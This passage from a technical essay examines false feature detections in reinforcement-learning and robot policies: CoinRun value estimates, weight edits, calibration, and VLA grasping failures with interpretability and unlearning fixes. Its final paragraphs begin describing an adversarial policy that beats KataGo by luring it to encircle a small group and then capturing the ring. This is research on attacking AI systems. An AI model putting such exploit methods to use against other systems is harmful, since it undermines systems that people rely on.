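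The distance the curve moves matters because each position in layer 2b draws on a patch of the image 24 pixels wide, so a wall within about 12 pixels can change the coin feature's response. If the curve moves further than that from the wall and the coin feature weakens, the early layers were relying partly on the wall to recognise a coin. If the feature stays just as strong but the value estimate falls, the later layers were giving a coin more weight beside a wall.

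The move should also be an even number of pixels in each direction. The network pools pixels in blocks of two before layer 2b, so an odd shift changes which pixels fall into the same block. A network that recognises tiny configurations of pixels might stop responding to the curve for that reason alone. Testing a dozen positions would be safer than testing one.

In the buzzsaw case, the edits would separate the effect of the character from that of the real saw. The game also draws its character in beige and green, so recolouring it need not produce an image unlike those the game normally shows the network. If the grey-blue character caused the fall in value, recolouring it should bring the value back to about 94% with the saw still in view, and deleting the saw should leave most of the fall in place. If the saw caused the fall, these results should be reversed. Testing all four combinations,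 with and without each edit, would show whether the fall depended on both together. Placing the crouching character on a plain background would test whether the mottled scenery contributed.

#### Keeping the edits fair

Atrey and colleagues sort changes to an image into three kinds. A distortion changes pixels without changing anything in the game. A semantics-preserving change alters the game but keeps the concept of interest intact, for example by moving the bricks and tunnel together. A "fat-hand" change (the term comes from the study of causation) alters something relevant that the researcher meant to leave alone.

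Covering the curve with a grey square would be a distortion, because grey squares never appear in the network's training images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reviews evidence that filling regions with a fixed value can confound tests of attributions, which led other researchers to use more natural replacements. In CoinRun, the safest edits use the game's own drawings and are made at full resolution, before the image is shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels as usual. Moving the wall instead of the curve would be a fat-hand change, because walls also give the network information about the end of the level.

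As a control, recolouring a same-sized piece of scenery elsewhere in the frame should not change the value. If that edit also lowers the value by three points, the network is sensitive to almost any change in this frame, and the result for the curve means little.

### Removing a feature from the weights

In one large-scale intervention, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights so that the later layers could no longer receive a chosen feature, then counted the agent's deaths by cause.

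Let *v* be the feature's direction, a list of 32 numbers with one weight for each channel of layer 2b. The edit uses the matrix

*P* = *I* − *vv*ᵀ/‖*v*‖²

where *I* is the matrix that leaves every list unchanged and ‖*v*‖² is the sum of the squares of *v*. For the activations *a* at one position, this gives

*Pa* = *a* − (*v*·*a*/‖*v*‖²)*v*

The edit subtracts the component of *a* that lies along *v*. For example, with two channels, if *v* = (2, 1) and *a* = (4, 3), then *v*·*a* is 11 and ‖*v*‖² is 5, so the edit subtracts 11/5 = 2.2 times *v*. This leaves (−0.4, 0.8), which has no component along *v* because 2 × (−0.4) + 1 × 0.8 = 0. Most directions in this network lay close to a single channel, so the edit was roughly equivalent to disconnecting that channel.

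The researchers multiplied *P* into the weights of the next convolutional layer, which applies it at every position in every frame. They made one network blind to buzzsaws in this way and another blind to enemies moving left. They also ran the original network on a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. Each row below comes from 10,000 levels and gives the percentage that the agent lost to each cause:

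| | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature led to about 34 times as many deaths by buzzsaw, with no increase in any other kind of death. This is strong evidence that the label is right and that the policy uses the feature, which attributions of the value function could not have shown.

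The network detects buzzsaws partly through this feature and partly in other ways. Making the saws invisible raised the failure rate by 31.8 percentage points, while removing the feature raised it by 12.4, about 39% as much. Hilton and colleagues tried repeating the edit but could not get beyond about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities.

The edit for left-moving enemies was less selective. Deaths from these enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69%, but deaths from right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can change direction, so an enemy that the agent missed on its way left might kill it after turning round. The removed direction may also have contributed a little to detecting enemies moving right, and the percentages fit either explanation.

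These results validate the feature labels but do not test the two hallucinations, because Hilton and colleagues did not report running the edited networks on those frames. Running them would be quick, since the weights are public. If the fall in the buzzsaw frame came through the buzzsaw feature, the buzzsaw-blind network should show a much smaller fall from the previous frame to that one. A fall of the usual size would be harder to interpret, because the network's other saw detectors might also have responded to the crouching character.

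The coin label has less support, since neither edit removed the coin feature. Removing it everywhere would also remove some of the agent's information about speed, because the same direction responds to the white velocity square. A rise in failures could then come from losing either the coin information or the speed information. For the coin frame, it is better to change the activation only where the curve is.

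### Reasonable uncertainty

Even if all of these tests show that the character's outline lowered the value through the buzzsaw feature, the network's estimate may not be a mistake. Some crouching figures and some saws might produce such similar activations in the network's early layers that the best estimate lies between the value for a figure and the value for a saw.

Let *p* be the probability that the network in effect gives to a buzzsaw. The value is then a weighted average of what it would be without a saw and with one:

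*V* = (1 − *p*)*V*_without + *pV*_with

With *V*_without at 94% and *V* at 85%, the equation gives

*p* = (94 − 85)/(94 − *V*_with)

If a real saw at that spot would lower the value to 40%, *p* is 9/54, or about 17%. But the 40% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Assumed value with a real buzzsaw | Implied *p* |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 70% | 38% |
| 80% | 64% |

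The nine-point fall could mean that the network assigns a low probability to something deadly or a high probability to something fairly harmless. No ordinary frame can show which explanation is right, because a saw exactly where the character stands would already have killed it. A researcher could insert real saws at various distances from the character and use the resulting values as a guide.

The coin case is harder to explain as a small hedge. A real coin could have added at most five points to the 95%, so if the averaging model is right, a rise of three points means the network gave a coin a probability *p* of at least 60%.

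#### Why a hedge can be correct

A good value function should produce a weighted average for an ambiguous image. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for tasks that end in success or failure in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*. They score a prediction by its squared distance from the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0, and average over many runs. The true value function minimises this average, called the Brier score. CoinRun's discounting changes only the target, from 1 to the discounted reward.

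The score splits into two parts:

E[(*F* − *η*)²] + E[*η*(1 − *η*)]

Here *F* is the prediction, *η* is the success rate among runs with that prediction, and E means the average. The first part measures calibration. It is zero if the success rate always matches the prediction, for example if 85% of the runs with a prediction of 85% succeed. The second part measures how well the predictions separate successes from failures.

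In a hypothetical group of look-alike frames, one in six contains a real saw. Ignoring discounting, the agent succeeds in 40% of the frames with a saw and 94% of the others, so its overall success rate is 85%. A network that predicts 85% for every frame is perfectly calibrated because, as Francis-Meretzki and colleagues note, a constant prediction is calibrated if it equals the average success rate. Its expected squared error is 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.128. A network that could tell the two kinds of frame apart would predict 40% or 94%. It would also be calibrated, but its expected squared error would be lower, at about 0.087.

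#### Testing a group of similar frames

One frame cannot show whether 17% was a fair estimate, just as one dry day cannot show whether a 17% forecast of rain was. The test needs many frames from new levels in which the buzzsaw feature responds about as strongly in about the same part of the image. If about 170 of 1,000 such frames contain a real saw there, the estimate was fair. If only five do, it was much too high, and the original fall was too large even as a response to uncertainty.

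The group has to cover responses near the character, because the right probability of a saw exactly at the centre is simply zero.

The researcher can also compare predictions with actual rewards. If the true success rate is 94%, the average outcome over 100 frames, each from a different level, has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so a nine-point error would be detectable. Detecting the three-point rise in the coin case would take closer to 1,000 frames.

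The frames must be chosen by what the feature did in each one, without looking at the next frame. Hilton and colleagues found their cases with advantage estimates, which use what happened afterwards. This biases the selection, because frames in which the value falls and recovers at once are those in which the danger proved unreal. Even if 17% were a perfectly fair hedge, five out of six frames hedged this way would contain no saw, and a search for quick recoveries would return exactly those.

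Grouping frames by their predicted value alone is too coarse. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define a value function as calibrated if

*V*(*s*) = E[*r* + *γV*(*s*′) | *V*(*s*)]

where *s*′ is the next situation. Among all situations with the same predicted value, the prediction must equal the average of the reward plus the discounted value one step later. This is convenient, because nobody has to wait for the level to end. But they call it a minimal requirement, since errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group. If ten hallucinated frames sit among 10,000 frames with a value of 85%, and each should have been 94%, the group's average is wrong by less than a hundredth of a point.

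Good calibration depends partly on how the value function is trained. *Start Classifying* (2026) reports that, for language models, value functions trained to choose among ranges of values have lower calibration error than those trained to predict a single number. The agent's low failure rate on CoinRun therefore doesn't guarantee that its value function is calibrated on unusual frames.

Even when a network's uncertainty is calibrated, it may come from the network's poor vision rather than an unclear image. To tell these apart, a researcher could train a separate classifier to distinguish crouching characters from saws in the same 64 by 64 images. If the classifier is almost always right, the images contained enough information and the CoinRun network failed to use it. That would be a reason to improve the network, but a calibrated 17% would still not be a hallucinated buzzsaw, which requires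 a confident false response.

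## Robot policies that act on missing objects and unachieved states

Researchers have done more interventions of this kind on robot policies than on the CoinRun network. These policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Developers start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it largely by imitation, adjusting it to reproduce the movements in recorded demonstrations of each task.

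Imitation learning uses no reward, so the results apply to learned control in general and only indirectly to reinforcement learning. A policy trained this way has no value function, so a false detection can appear only in its hidden layers or its movements. Its training data also contain few mistakes, because in most demonstrations the object is in its usual place and the grasp works. An agent trained by reinforcement learning would sometimes close its hand on nothing and receive no reward, which would discourage the behavior. Failures that are common in VLAs may therefore be rarer in agents that learn from their own attempts.

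### Grasping at an empty place

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, pointed out that its test tasks are almost copies of its training tasks. The instruction, objects and background stay the same, and the objects' starting positions shift by amounts too small to see, so a policy could score over 90% by memorising movements.

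To find out whether policies were doing this, the researchers changed the scenes. In one task, the robot has to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they removed the bottle, the arm still reached for where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. The arm also made nearly the same movement when they replaced the instruction with random letters.

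These demonstrations were qualitative, so they do not show how often a policy grasps at nothing. LIBERO-PRO's quantitative tests change the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings, but the task always remains possible. Zhou and colleagues tested three VLAs, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts per task. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once an object was moved more than about 0.2 simulator distance units, and π0.5 once it was moved about 0.4. In one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts and the other two in none.

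Zhou and colleagues describe the grasp at the empty place as a perceptual hallucination, but the behaviour alone doesn't show that. Someone who has just moved house may reach for a light switch where it was in the old house, without seeing a switch there. A hallucinated feature would have to respond as if the bottle were there, and they could not observe this because they only changed the inputs and watched the arm. They themselves explain that the policy replays a familiar movement without checking whether the object is there, which would not involve a false detection.

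An impossible action need not involve a perceptual error at all. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, define an action *a* in physical state *s* as an action hallucination if

*f*_phys(*s*, *a*) = 0

where *f*_phys is 1 for actions that are physically valid and 0 for the rest. The definition does not mention what the policy detected.

Soh and Lim also describe a cause unrelated to vision, which could affect even a policy that sees perfectly. Many VLAs produce an action by transforming random noise. Suppose the arm can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and one noise value leads to a left-hand path and another to a right-hand path. If the transformation is continuous, moving gradually from one noise value to the other also changes the path gradually, so some value in between must send the arm into the obstacle. When Soh and Lim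 trained a model on actions that fell into two separate groups, noise values at the boundary between the groups did produce forbidden actions.

### Where the arm goes when the object moves

An arm that returns to an object's old place could be following the scene, the instruction or a false detection. To separate these explanations, *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran six VLAs on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed.

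In one test, researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five of the six models never closed the gripper on the requested object. In 796 of 800 attempts, they closed it where that object had been in the demonstrations. The sixth model, π0.5, closed it there in 121 of 200 attempts and on the requested object in 42. The other object now stood in that position, so these arms were picking up the wrong object rather than closing on empty space.

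In another test, the researchers kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it. Three models mostly went to the location from the scene's original task, as if the instruction had not changed. The other three, all from the π family, usually went to where the newly requested object had been in training, although it was now somewhere else. π0 did this in 197 of 200 attempts and π0.5 in 157. Zhang and colleagues call the first behavior a scene shortcut and the second an instruction shortcut. Either could explain the salad dressing result, because the scene and the instruction were both familiar and only the bottle was missing.

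Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the models had located the requested object. A VLA divides its input into tokens, such as small image patches and pieces of words, and has further tokens for the action it is producing. In each layer, attention weights determine how much information a token takes from each of the others. The researchers measured the attention weights from the tokens for an object's name to different patches of the image.

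In π0.5, attention from an object's name followed the object. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%. In repeats with eight other objects, at most 2% of the attention stayed at the old position. Across all nine objects, attention from the name to the moved object averaged 6.4 times the image average. When the researchers named a different object, attention to the same patches was only 1.3 times the average. In π0, attention to the named object was slightly below average, so there was no sign that the model had located it.

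### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

Attention shows where a token gets information, but not whether that information affects the arm. To test whether it does, Zhang and colleagues masked each of the two pathways by which the instruction can reach the action tokens. On the grounding pathway, information from the instruction passes through the image tokens to the action tokens. On the direct pathway, it goes straight to the action tokens. The researchers masked each pathway by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer.

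They also counted more strictly. In two of the five tasks, the moved object stood at a place the arm had learned to visit for other tasks, so the arm might have gone there out of habit. They stopped counting those cases as reaches but kept the attempts in the total. Each row below covers 200 attempts by π0.5 with the requested object moved:

| | First closed on the moved object | First closed at its training place | Completed the task |
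|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing masked | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding pathway masked | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct pathway masked | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both masked | 4 | 86 | 8 |

With the direct pathway masked, the number of tasks the arm completed is higher than the number of reaches in the table, because the strict count excludes 40 cases in the two doubtful tasks where the arm closed on the moved object.

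Masking the grounding pathway eliminated every reach, so π0.5 was using the location it had found for the object. The number of reaches more than doubled when the direct pathway was masked, so something on that pathway had been steering the arm away from the object.

The masking results suggest that π0.5 did not mistake the object at the old place for the requested one. Such a mistake would most likely have arisen on the grounding pathway, where the model matches the name to the image, so masking that pathway should have stopped the arm from going to the old place. But the gripper still closed there 112 times, compared with 119 without masking. Masking the direct pathway almost halved the number, although it would have left such a mistake intact.

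In a further experiment on the direct pathway, the researchers blocked all instructions from reaching the image tokens and gave the action tokens an instruction for a different object. In the orange juice task, the arm went to the place where that other object had been during training in all 50 attempts, compared with 30 when the action tokens received no instruction. The words were therefore enough to direct the arm to a place learned in training. The failure counts as a shortcut overriding sight because the network had located the object, but the instruction had a stronger influence on the arm.

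Training does little to correct this behavior. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct pathway masked. Locating the object and relying on its usual position lead to the same movement unless someone moves the object, much as detecting the coin and detecting the end wall lead to the same value in CoinRun.

With both masks in place, no part of the instruction could influence the arm, but it still closed at one of the two familiar places in 160 of 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the image may cause this. They also point out that the direct pathway isn't independent of vision, because the instruction tokens already contain information from the image.

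One of their measurements could reflect a partial false detection. When only the request changed, the name's attention to the requested object was 4.5 times the image average, and its attention to whatever stood in that object's training position was 2.3 times the average. π0.5 may have weakly treated the other object as the requested one, or the name may have drawn attention to a familiar location. Distinguishing these explanations would require a feature that identifies the object.

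#### Strengthening what the policy has located

Zhang and colleagues turned the masks into a correction. π0.5 produces movements by starting from random noise and changing it in small steps, and a velocity *v* gives the direction of each step. They computed the velocity again with the grounding pathway masked and with the direct pathway masked. The differences from *v* are the grounding effect *v*_g and the direct effect *v*_d. Each step then uses

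*v* + 5*v*_g − *v*_d

which amplifies the grounding effect and removes the direct one. They did not retrain the model or tell it where the object was. On ten tasks with moved objects, the share of attempts in which the gripper first closed on the right object rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

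The correction worked only where the network had located the object. For a bottle of barbecue sauce, the name's attention was not much stronger on the right object than on others, and the correction added no reaches. In π0, it raised reaches from 0 to 6 in 500. A policy can therefore fail in the same visible way whether or not it has located the object.

### Acting on a state that was not reached

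Robots can also continue a task after a step has failed. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use "state hallucination" for a policy that keeps acting on a physical state that it has not achieved. They distinguish three types:

- In a grasp hallucination, the gripper closes in free space without touching the target. A grasp that touches the object and slips does not count.
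- In a transport hallucination, the gripper stays closed after a failed grasp and travels to the destination without the object.
- In a place hallucination, the gripper opens at the destination with nothing in it.

These definitions describe what the robot does. An arm that closes its gripper on nothing at a memorised place commits a grasp hallucination, whatever its network has detected. A small error in judging distance would also count if the fingers missed the object completely. Transport is stronger evidence that the policy represents the object as held, because moving an empty gripper to the basket makes sense only as the next step after a successful grasp. But a policy that replays a whole sequence of movements would do this too, without that representation.

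The earlier standard for agents with memory also applies here. Treating the object as held may be reasonable when the fingers hide the place where it should be, but not when the cameras still show it lying on the table. Lee and colleagues' labels depend on the true state of the robot and object, or on what a person can observe in real trials, and do not separate these two situations.

Lee and colleagues studied OpenVLA in LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with changes to features such as lighting and backgrounds, and π0.5 in RoboCasa's simulated kitchens. OpenVLA hallucinated in 70% of attempts. Grasp hallucinations also occurred in 70%, so every attempt with a hallucination included one. Transport hallucinations occurred in 38% and place hallucinations in 16%. For π0.5, the overall rate was 40%, with transport hallucinations in only 7.6%. Most of the counted hallucinations are therefore grippers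 closing on nothing, and the more telling errors are less common, especially in π0.5.

The researchers also compared attention in failed and successful attempts. In the failures they show, the action tokens attended less to the gripper and the target and more to the background. This looks more like poor use of the relevant patches than a strong response to a missing object. The researchers then looked for features associated with the failures.

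### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input after passing it through a restricted middle layer. In a sparse autoencoder, the middle layer has many units, but only a few can be active at once. Lee and colleagues trained theirs on the activations of image tokens inside the VLAs. Each list of activations *x* becomes approximately a sum of learned directions:

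*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*₄₀₉₆*d*₄₀₉₆

Each *d* is a direction in the policy's activations, and each *z* is how strongly the corresponding feature is present. The autoencoder has 4,096 features and sets all but the 100 strongest to zero for each image token. With thousands of directions instead of the handful used on CoinRun, a single feature can represent something quite specific.

The autoencoder doesn't name its features. Lee and colleagues selected them by the outcome of the attempt, not by example patches as on CoinRun. They averaged each feature's activation over a region of the image, such as the gripper or the target, and took its highest value during the attempt. They then averaged these peaks over hallucinated failures (*H*), clean successes without any hallucination (*S*) and other failures (*F*). A feature's hallucination score in a region is

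*H* − ½(*S* + *F*)

and its success score is the same contrast with *S* and *H* exchanged. To choose which features to suppress, they added the difference *H* − *F* to the hallucination score and subtracted the success score. Collecting the terms gives

2.5*H* − 1.5*S* − *F*

The five feature-region combinations with the highest totals became targets for suppression, and the five with the highest success scores became targets for strengthening.

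### Unlearning the selected features

Lee and colleagues call their method SOUL, for "sparse feature policy unlearning". It keeps the autoencoder fixed and trains small additions to the policy's weights. On samples from hallucinated failures, training reduces the average squared activation of the suppression targets. On samples from clean successes, it increases the average activation of the targets to strengthen. The quantity that training minimises is

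*L* = mean(*z*²) over suppression targets − *λ* mean(*z*) over targets to strengthen

where *λ* sets the balance. Unlike the CoinRun weight edits, which removed a single direction, SOUL can change many other activations on the way to its goal.

As a baseline, the researchers used gradient ascent, which trains the policy to get worse at predicting the actions it took in hallucinated failures. The last column below comes from subtracting successes and hallucinated failures from 100%:

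| | Any hallucination | Transport hallucination | Clean success | Failure without hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, original | 70.0% | 38.0% | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| OpenVLA, gradient ascent | 84.0% | 62.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| OpenVLA, SOUL | 44.0% | 20.0% | 52.0% | 4.0% |
| π0.5, original | 40.0% | 7.6% | 39.0% | 21.0% |
| π0.5, gradient ascent | 60.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| π0.5, SOUL | 22.9% | 3.8% | 52.4% | 24.7% |

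Averaged over the two settings, SOUL lowered the hallucination rate from 55.0% to 33.5% and raised clean success from 27.5% to 52.2%. Gradient ascent made both worse, but it is a weak baseline. It trains the policy to avoid certain actions without training it on what to do instead, so it largely destroyed the policy's ability to do the tasks.

The researchers fine-tuned each of the two models for its task, then ran 50 attempts across them on a real robot arm. With SOUL, clean success rose by an average of 20 percentage points and hallucinated failures fell by 22. The small number of attempts leaves a fair amount of uncertainty, though the direction agrees with the simulations. Across attempts that originally succeeded and steps that were originally free of hallucination, about 89% stayed that way, but SOUL made the rest worse.

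The method is clearly useful, but it may not act only on hallucinations. As the last column of the table shows, OpenVLA's failures without any hallucination also fell, from 14% to 4%. SOUL may have improved how that policy handles changed lighting and backgrounds in general, which would also reduce hallucinations. In π0.5, failures without hallucination rose slightly, which fits an effect more specific to hallucinations.

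### Whether the features represent a false state

A robot that falsely represents an object as held should activate the feature it normally uses for a held object. That feature would also be active in clean successes, where the robot really does hold the object. But Lee and colleagues' selection score subtracts activity in clean successes, so it works against such a feature. Some invented values show the effect:

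| Kind of feature | *H* | *S* | *F* | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Object held", falsely active in hallucinated failures | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Active in every kind of failure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Active only in hallucinated failures | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The feature that best fits the definition of a hallucinated feature gets the lowest score. A feature that responds to any kind of trouble gets a higher score, and could overtake the specific feature if its activations were generally larger, because the score does not adjust for activation size.

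There is an exception, because the score applies to a feature in a particular region. If the "object held" feature normally responded at the gripper but responded in the background during failures, it would score highly for the background. This would resemble the CoinRun coin feature responding to scenery. Checking for it would require showing that the same feature responds at the gripper when the robot holds an object.

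A feature that is active only in hallucinated failures might respond to an empty closed gripper, in which case it would represent the true state. It might instead respond to lighting that makes the policy fail, although Lee and colleagues found similar patterns across tasks and visual conditions, which makes this less likely. It could also be part of the command to close the gripper too early. The features become active around the hallucinated event, but one that becomes active only after the gripper has closed cannot have caused it to close.

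The unlearning results are some evidence that the features contribute to the failure. Without the part of the training that strengthens success features, the average hallucination rate was 36.8%, close to the full method's 33.5%, so suppressing the selected features seems to account for most of the improvement. But a feature can contribute to a failure without representing a false state, and the training may have changed more than these features. A useful control would suppress five equally active features chosen at random, to measure how much this kind of training helps regardless of which features it suppresses.

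Lee and colleagues have therefore found features that predict state hallucinations and probably contribute to them. They have not shown that these features normally represent a held object or a completed grasp, so "hallucination feature" is best read as a label for when a feature is active rather than for what it represents.

### Changing the state while the policy runs

Changing the physical state at an unusual moment is a better test of what an activation represents. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this with MolmoBot, a VLA run in simulated houses. The researchers trained a probe on its activations to detect whether the gripper was touching the target object. The probe was right in 91.3% of cases, compared with 65% for always giving the more common answer.

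Contact normally happens at a predictable point in the task, so the probe might have learned the timing rather than contact itself. To rule this out, the researchers stopped the arm and moved the object into the gripper early, or pulled it away during a grasp. The probe still detected contact well above chance, so the activations carry information about contact beyond its usual timing.

A probe like this could help settle the question about state hallucination. If it indicated contact during a transport hallucination, when the hand is empty, that would suggest the network represents a false state. If it correctly indicated no contact, the policy would have the right information but fail to act on it, much as π0.5 did with moved objects. Researchers would still need to check whether a false reading was the probe's own error.

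The same study used edits to activations to separate the state a policy represents from the command it gives. In MolmoBot, the researchers changed the activations to those for a wrist turned by 20 or 40 degrees. The policy then commanded a turn in the opposite direction, about a third of a degree for every degree of the edit, as if correcting an unwanted rotation. They call this an edit to the policy's "belief". For the gripper, they worked backwards from the output to find edits that reversed the open or close command, and they call these action edits.

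Lee and colleagues' features could be tested the same way, by adding them to a clean attempt before the hand reaches the object. If the features represent a held object, the arm should stop reaching and start moving towards the destination. If they are part of the command to close the gripper, the gripper should close. If they only accompany failures, the attempt should continue much as before.

#### A still arm

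MolmoBot also provides the closest case of a false state inside a policy. At each decision after the first, it receives the current camera frames and frames from eight steps earlier. It does not receive its own previous actions, so it must infer the task's progress from the images and joint positions. The researchers trained a probe to identify the task's phase (reaching, grasping, transporting or placing). Its accuracy averaged 92% across the four phases, compared with 25% for guessing.

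They then made the arm appear to have stopped by showing the policy the current frame twice. During reaching, the phase indicated by the probe shifted towards grasping, and the share of steps with a command to close the gripper rose by 43 percentage points. During placing, the apparent pause lowered that share by 68 points, so the gripper tended to open. During transport, it had no effect on the gripper. The researchers suggest that in the demonstrations the arm usually stops when the gripper opens or closes, so a still arm prompts the policy to open or close it.

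Only the result for reaching clearly looks like a false state. During reaching, the activations resembled those of a grasp before the grasp had begun, and the policy issued the command to close the gripper. In Lee and colleagues' terms, closing the gripper at that point would often be a grasp hallucination. During placing, the probe mostly continued to indicate placing, and releasing the object is part of that phase anyway.

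The network also contained evidence against the false phase. Probes of MolmoBot's image-processing layers estimated the distance to the target with an error of about 1.3 cm at close range and 3.6 cm farther away. If that information was available during the pauses, the policy gave more weight to the arm's stillness than to the remaining distance.

This case still falls short of a hallucinated feature. The pause was artificial, and the false state was a phase of the task rather than an object. The researchers did not change the phase activations alone to see whether the gripper command followed, so the still arm may have affected the activations and the command separately. The explanation also depends on the policy receiving two frames. A policy that receives one frame at a time cannot detect from the images that the arm has stopped, so its early grasps would need another explanation.

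## What hallucinated features imply for trust in a policy

A gripper that closes too early fails visibly, but the two false detections in CoinRun changed the value estimate for one frame and had no visible effect on play. A false response does harm only if it changes the agent's action and not just its value estimate. It must also last, or occur when a single action decides the outcome, and the later frames must leave too little chance to recover. Most false responses probably don't meet all of these conditions, and researchers can measure each one.

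### From a false feature to a different action

The CoinRun network computes its value and its action probabilities with separate final weights, so a false response that moves the value by nine points may leave the actions almost alone, or the reverse. To find out, a researcher can use activation patching to compute the nine action probabilities with and without the false response. Half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs, measures the change:

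*d* = ½ Σₐ |π_with(*a*) − π_without(*a*)|

If *d* is 0.02, the false response changes the action in about one draw out of 50. Hilton and colleagues relied on the errors' short duration and do not report this comparison for either frame.

A different action is often harmless. Let *Q*(*a*) be the true chance of completing the level after action *a*. The cost of the false response in that frame is

Σₐ (π_without(*a*) − π_with(*a*)) *Q*(*a*)

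Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false saw lowers the probability of running right from 90% to 80% and raises the probability of jumping from 5% to 15%. On open ground, where the agent has a 95% chance of getting through the level safely after running and a 94.9% chance after jumping, this shift lowers the agent's overall chance by 0.01 percentage points. Under a real saw, where the chance is still 95% after running but only 45% after jumping, the same shift lowers it by five points. A researcher could estimate *Q* by saving the game at that frame and playing on several hundred times after each action.

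Duration matters in a similar way. If *d* stays at 0.02, the chance of at least one changed action is 2% over one frame and 64% over 50 frames.

Because of how CoinRun's controls work, a single false frame could still start a jump that lasts much longer than the error. After the agent presses "up", the character jumps as soon as the program samples any other action. Pressing "down" immediately after "up" cancels the jump, so the agent has a chance to correct the error on the next frame.

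The buzzsaw case may have come close to such a moment. The game has a separate drawing for a character about to jump, and this is probably the crouching pose that the network mistook for a saw. If so, the error occurred just when "down" would have cancelled the jump. That would also explain why the error ended so soon, since the character leaves this pose when the jump begins. In the coin case, the error more likely ended because the scenery moved. The network has no memory, so neither error could continue after the image that caused it was gone.

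To test how much the error's short duration protected the agent, researchers could add a buzzsaw response at a fixed place in layer 2b for one, ten or 50 frames, run several thousand levels at each duration, and count the failures. If the failure rate hardly rose at 50 frames, the policy would be robust to this error. A steep rise would mean that the agent had depended on the errors being short.

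### Where a false value does damage without changing the policy

An error in the value estimate that does not change the current action can still affect later ones through training, because a hallucinated saw raises the advantage estimate for whatever the character did in that frame. Occasional errors should mostly average out over a large batch of play. An error that tends to coincide with one action would not average out, and training would favour that action for no good reason until the value function improved.

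Planning gives false values a more direct influence. A planner predicts where several possible moves would lead, estimates the value of each outcome and takes the move with the highest estimate. Suppose nine moves are worth 95% and a tenth is worth 93%, but the value function falsely detects a coin after the tenth and adds three points. The planner then picks the tenth move, which is the worst, because its estimate is now 96%. Considering more moves does not necessarily help, since it also gives more chances for some estimate to be too high.

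People may also use the value as a warning signal, for instance by stopping a robot when its estimated chance of success drops below 90%. The buzzsaw frame, at 85%, would set off a false alarm. A false coin is worse because it can hide a real danger. If the danger lowers the value to 88% and the false coin adds three points, the estimate is 91% and the robot keeps going. Waiting for three low frames in a row would remove the one-frame false alarms and delay each real alarm by two frames, but it would not fix a false estimate that lasts.

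### Two readings of the success rate

Read favourably, the CoinRun result suggests that a strong agent tolerates brief errors. Despite its visual shortcuts, the network completes more than 99% of new levels, so false detections can have caused failures in fewer than 1% of them.

That ceiling is a little uncertain. Hilton and colleagues write that the agent fails around one level in 200, or 0.5%, but the causes of failure in their own test add up to 0.73%, or about one in 137. Over 10,000 levels, that is 73 failures, while a true rate of 0.5% would produce about 50, give or take seven, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The lower figure may be a loose rounding or come from a different test, so the higher one is the safer ceiling.

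On the less favourable reading, a high success rate hides errors that could last longer under different conditions. The network always gives the same response to the same image, so a false detection persists until the image changes. If the network falsely detected a saw and the character waited, the image would stay the same and the error would continue until a randomly sampled action moved the character. New scenery could also prolong an error if it repeated a coin-like curve across the whole background.

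Both readings fit the data, because the tests covered only ordinary levels, where the favourable reading is well supported. The other reading depends on whether something will make the errors last, and CoinRun has no opponent that would try to. The best evidence about strong agents that do face such an opponent comes from Go.

### KataGo and circular groups

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

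KataGo is a Go program trained by reinforcement learning on games against itself, and at the time of those tests it was much stronger than any human professional. Its network estimates the chance of winning and gives a probability for each move. A tree search uses both to explore possible continuations before choosing a move. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program evaluates per move.

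Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. This adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by building a small group, letting KataGo surround that group with a ring of stones, and then surrounding and capturing the ring.

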